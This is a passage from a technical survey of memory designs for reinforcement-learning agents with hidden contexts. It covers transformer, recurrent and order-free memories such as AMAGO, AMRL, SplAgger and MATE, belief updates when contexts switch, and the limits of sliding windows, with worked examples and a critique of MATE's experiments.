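*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) took the transformer approach much further, with an agent that trains a single transformer, shared by its policy and critic, on whole episodes of stored experience. The agent learns values for several discount factors at once and normally acts on the values for a factor of at least 0.999, so that it plans over long periods. It solved the passive T-maze at lengths up to 10,000 steps, the longest that fit in the graphics processor's memory.

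On nine recall tasks from POPGym, a benchmark for memory, AMAGO averaged 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier recurrent agent. The two agents also used different learning algorithms. But when Grigsby and colleagues replaced AMAGO's transformer with a GRU on some of these tasks, the results suggested that the transformer was the main reason for the gain.

A longer window isn't always better. On robot-arm tasks where the agent could infer the goal from a few rewards, agents with windows of every length did almost equally well in training, but those with longer windows succeeded slightly less often on new goals. Grigsby and colleagues suspect overfitting.

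When an agent trains on many different tasks, training can concentrate on the tasks with the largest returns. If one task has returns around 1,000 and another around 1, a 10 per cent error in predicting each gives squared errors of 10,000 and 0.01, so the first task dominates training. This problem has little to do with memory, and it can arise even when the tasks are easy to tell apart. For example, an agent may need only one look at a table to distinguish door-opening from picking up a block.

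*AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) replaced the squared error with a classification of returns into ranges. Its policy learns to imitate stored actions whose estimated value is above average, regardless of the margin. Neither change requires telling the agent which task it is in.

### Memory without order

*AMRL* (Beck, Ciosek and colleagues, 2020) combines a recurrent network, an LSTM, with a memory that ignores order. At each step, half of the LSTM's output goes into a running average or maximum, and the other half goes straight to the policy. The agent can therefore use recent events in order and older events regardless of order.

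AMRL's main benefit was robustness to noise. In a 100-step T-maze, every design learned to recall the signal. When each observation also included a random number, the LSTM failed, while AMRL learned about as fast as before. Beck and colleagues explain this by how strongly a memory reflects the signal relative to the noise. This ratio fell roughly exponentially with time in an LSTM, but only in proportion to 1/t in an average.

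A plain sum did poorly in the AMRL tests, possibly because its values keep growing and the policy has to interpret them differently at each step. Order also mattered in some tasks. In one Minecraft maze, only a green signal followed by a red one meant "turn right", and AMRL with a maximum did far better than either an LSTM or an order-free memory alone.

AMRL also changed how gradients are calculated so that early inputs would keep influencing training. *SplAgger* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) found that this change made the gradients of the network's weights grow with the length of the history and severely reduced performance. SplAgger keeps the split memory but drops the altered gradient, and uses a hypernetwork to set the policy's weights. It learned two long-memory tasks that a plain recurrent network couldn't learn in the same time. The whole agent trained on reward alone, so an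 order-free memory can help without a separate task-inference loss.

Whether an average or a maximum works better depends on the kind of evidence. In one test, the agent had to tell whether two signals agreed, and the maximum did better because it records which signals have appeared. In another, a random indicator came up 50 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on the context. Without the recurrent half, the average did better, because a maximum can't record how often something has happened. With the recurrent half, both did equally well.

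An order-sensitive memory can speed up learning even when the optimal policy doesn't need it. In the Planning Game, an agent repeatedly has to reach new goals in an unfamiliar environment. A simple but inferior strategy is to search the whole environment again after each goal, which requires the agent to know that it has just reached one. SplAgger with its recurrent half learned this strategy early and improved from there, while the version without the recurrent half learned more slowly at first but ended with similar returns. These tests used three training runs per method.

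### One embedding per transition

MATE, introduced in May 2026, removes the recurrent half altogether. Its memory after t transitions x₁, …, x_t is

m_t = E(x₁) + E(x₂) + … + E(x_t),

where E is a trained network, and the policy receives the current state and m_t. After each step, the agent adds one embedding to the total.

A sum is a natural choice because the belief is a product of likelihoods, and logarithms turn products into sums. If there are M known contexts, let E(x) list the logarithm of the transition's likelihood in each. If no likelihood is zero, the total and the logarithms of the prior together give the exact belief. In the ten-step example, one number per transition is enough: +log 4 for an outcome that favours A and −log 4 for one that favours B. The total is d·log 4, where d is the lead.

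*MATE* shows the same for a context that is a single real number c. Suppose that the prior is flat and that each transition contributes a normal factor to the posterior, with mean μ and variance σ², as in PEARL. The embedding

E(x) = (μ/σ², 1/σ²)

adds up to the posterior mean divided by the posterior variance, and 1 divided by the posterior variance. The two estimates in the earlier PEARL example have embeddings (1, 1) and (6, 2). Their sum is (7, 3), which gives the same mean of 7/3 and variance of 1/3. A third factor with mean 2 and variance 1 adds (2, 1), which gives (9, 4), a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 0.25. The memory always consists of two numbers, however long the episode.

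### What the size guarantee proves

The real likelihoods may not have such a convenient form, so *MATE* also gives a general result. Let each transition be a list of n numbers within fixed limits, and let an episode have at most T steps. If the memory has

2nT + 1

numbers, then even a one-layer network with almost any choice of weights gives a different total for every different collection of transitions. A policy can therefore recover the whole collection from the total. The optimal policy needs only the current state and this collection, so some function of the state and the total reproduces it.

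The memory size that the theorem guarantees is sufficient grows with the length of the episode. For a simulated cheetah with 17 state variables and 6 motors, a transition has 17 + 6 + 1 + 17 = 41 numbers. For 200 steps, the theorem requires 16,401 numbers, about twice as many as the 8,200 in the raw list of transitions. The theorem proves that a sum can preserve all the information in the history, but not that it can compress the history. The memory in the experiments had 256 numbers, far fewer than the theorem requires.

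The theorem also assumes that the optimal policy is continuous, but an optimal policy often switches actions abruptly at a certain belief. A matching result for the value function is less affected by this assumption, because the optimal value changes continuously with the belief. Neither result shows that training will find suitable weights.

A task can require very little memory. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates that an agent in a T-maze with R possible signals has to carry only log₂ R bits through the corridor, or one bit for two signals, regardless of the corridor's length.

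In practice, MATE adds a trainable constant vector to its total and then rescales the result to a fixed length, because a growing input makes training unstable. Without the constant vector, seeing a transition once would give the same rescaled memory as seeing it twice, so the memory would not reflect how much evidence the agent had.

### MATE's results

The experiments compared MATE with an LSTM and a transformer, each with a single layer and a memory of the same size.

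| Benchmark | Steps | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated walking and running tasks | 200 | 3 | About equal to the other memories |
| Meta-World ML10, ten robot-arm tasks | 300 | 3 | Higher returns and faster learning |
| Passive T-maze, corridors of 200 to 600 | Set by the corridor | Best of 2 | Optimal, as was the transformer; the LSTM declined |
| Active T-maze, corridors of 200 to 600 | Set by the corridor | Best of 2 | Most consistent; the LSTM kept up to 400 |

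On the walking and running tasks, MATE's advantage is therefore that it uses fewer computing resources. Its better returns on ML10 came from tasks it had trained on, because the experiment didn't use the benchmark's five test tasks. The agent's observations also included information about objects and goals, so it mainly had to infer the type of task.

The T-maze results are weaker evidence. Reporting the better of two runs hides unreliable training, since a design that succeeds in half its runs would appear to succeed three times out of four. The mazes also differ from those in which transformers and LSTMs failed at 250 steps. The agent now sees its coordinates, the penalty depends on its speed, and in the active version it can't move towards the junction on its first step. MATE's success at 600 steps therefore doesn't show that a sum solves the credit-assignment problem in the original maze.

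A single-layer transformer is also a fairly weak baseline. Using two layers helped in the original active maze at moderate lengths, and AMAGO's transformer has several changes that stabilise training. How MATE would compare with a tuned agent of that kind remains unknown.

### When the context changes during an episode

An order-free memory is justified only if the context stays constant. Suppose that in the ten-step example the context switches between A and B with probability 0.05 after each step, and that the agent has seen three outcomes in favour of A and two in favour of B. With a constant context, its belief in A would be 0.8 in any order. With switching, the order matters:

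| Order of the outcomes | Belief in A for the next step | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| B, B, A, A, A | 0.85 | Left |
| A, A, A, B, B | 0.41 | Right |

These transitions have the same sum in both cases, so no policy that uses the sum can choose correctly in both. Including the step number in each transition would restore the order, but the network would then have to learn how quickly evidence goes out of date.

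If the agent knows the switching probabilities, it can still compute the belief exactly. In a hidden-mode model, the context follows its own Markov chain and moves from c to c′ with probability ρ(c, c′). Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, give the update

b_{t+1}(c′) ∝ p_{c′}(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · Σ_c ρ(c, c′) · b_t(c).

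The sum allows for a switch, and the first factor then adds the new evidence. The observed state and this belief are again enough for an optimal policy. Choi and co-authors studied such models in 2000 for finite sets of states and actions.

Ren and colleagues extend the approach to continuous states and learn the contexts from data. The designer sets only the maximum number of contexts, and a prior favours contexts that persist. The method then removes any context that the chain would rarely visit in the long run and redirects the transitions that passed through it. Tests included a drone taking off and a car turning left at a junction.

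Many contexts stay the same for a while and then change abruptly, as a viewer's tastes might. In *DynaMITE-RL*, Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) call each stable stretch a session. The agent doesn't see when a session ends, so it has to infer both the context and when it changes. In a grid where the goal alternates between two cells, a VariBAD agent stayed at the first cell after the goal had moved, while a DynaMITE-RL agent found the goal in the other cell.

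DynaMITE-RL makes three changes to VariBAD:

- The decoder reconstructs only the current session. Predicting the whole episode from one context would make the encoder explain transitions that belong to other contexts.
- The belief at the start of a session depends on the belief at the end of the previous one, so the network can learn how contexts tend to follow each other.
- Within a session, training penalises the encoder when its belief moves away from the session's final belief.

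The penalty is only roughly right. Liang and colleagues argue that new observations can only add information about a fixed context, but this is true only on average, as in Bordais and Raskin's card example. After a misleading outcome, a correct belief should temporarily move away from the true context.

Ada-Diffuser addresses how many observations are needed to learn a hidden context that can change at every step. Feng and colleagues prove that four consecutive steps are enough: two before the current step, the current one and one after it. The main condition is that different contexts produce sufficiently different behaviour. With unlimited data, a learner can then recover the posterior over contexts given those four steps, although its labels for the contexts may differ from the true ones.

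The posterior may still be broad after four steps, so an agent may not be able to identify the context by then. The agent also can't observe the next step before it acts. Ada-Diffuser therefore makes a provisional estimate of the current context and refines it as later steps become available.

When contexts change, an agent also needs a memory that can replace old information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with an endless T-maze, in which every corridor after the first requires the agent to rewrite its memory once (*ALER*, 2026). A recurrent design called fast and forgetful memory, in which old inputs fade, succeeded with more corridors than it had trained on. A transformer agent succeeded only with numbers of corridors within its training range. *CORA* (2026) cites experiments in which a transformer did well on finite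 memory tasks but a simple GRU agent beat it on endless ones.

### When old data can be dropped

The simplest way to limit memory is to keep only the last k steps. Ni and colleagues prove that if the next observation and the expected reward depend only on the last k observations and actions, then some optimal policy needs no more than those. For instance, two successive positions are enough to work out a robot's hidden velocity.

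A hidden constant context usually violates this condition, because even the oldest outcome affects the probability of the next one. In the ten-step example, an agent that follows the majority of its last three outcomes averages 7.02, close to the 7.21 of full memory. But it keeps making mistakes after it has seen enough outcomes that it should know the context. Over 1,000 steps it loses about 63 compared with the informed policy, while an agent that uses its last nine outcomes loses about 12. With full memory the loss stays below 0.84.

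The agent could drop the old outcomes without loss if it kept the lead. After a revealing transition that leaves only one possible context, it could also drop them if it remembered that context. A pure window drops the old outcomes without keeping the lead or the identified context.

Random switching between contexts makes it safer for an agent to remember only a window of recent history. With two contexts and a switching probability of ε, the difference between the log-odds of any two beliefs is multiplied by at most 1 − 2ε at each step, whatever the agent observes. New evidence shifts both log-odds equally, and the chance of a switch then pulls them together. With ε = 0.05, an agent that forgets everything older than 50 steps and starts from even odds has odds within about 1.5 per cent of the exact ones. With ε = 0 the factor is 1, so the gap between the log-odds of a wrong starting belief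 and those of the correct one never shrinks.

If the agent knows that the environment has drawn a new context independently of the old one, evidence about the old context no longer helps it identify the current one. That evidence may still help the agent learn what the contexts are like.

An agent can also learn what to keep in memory. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) compares learned memory management with fixed windows in the passive T-maze. The learned memory soon matched a window long enough to include the signal and did better than a shorter window, especially in long corridors.
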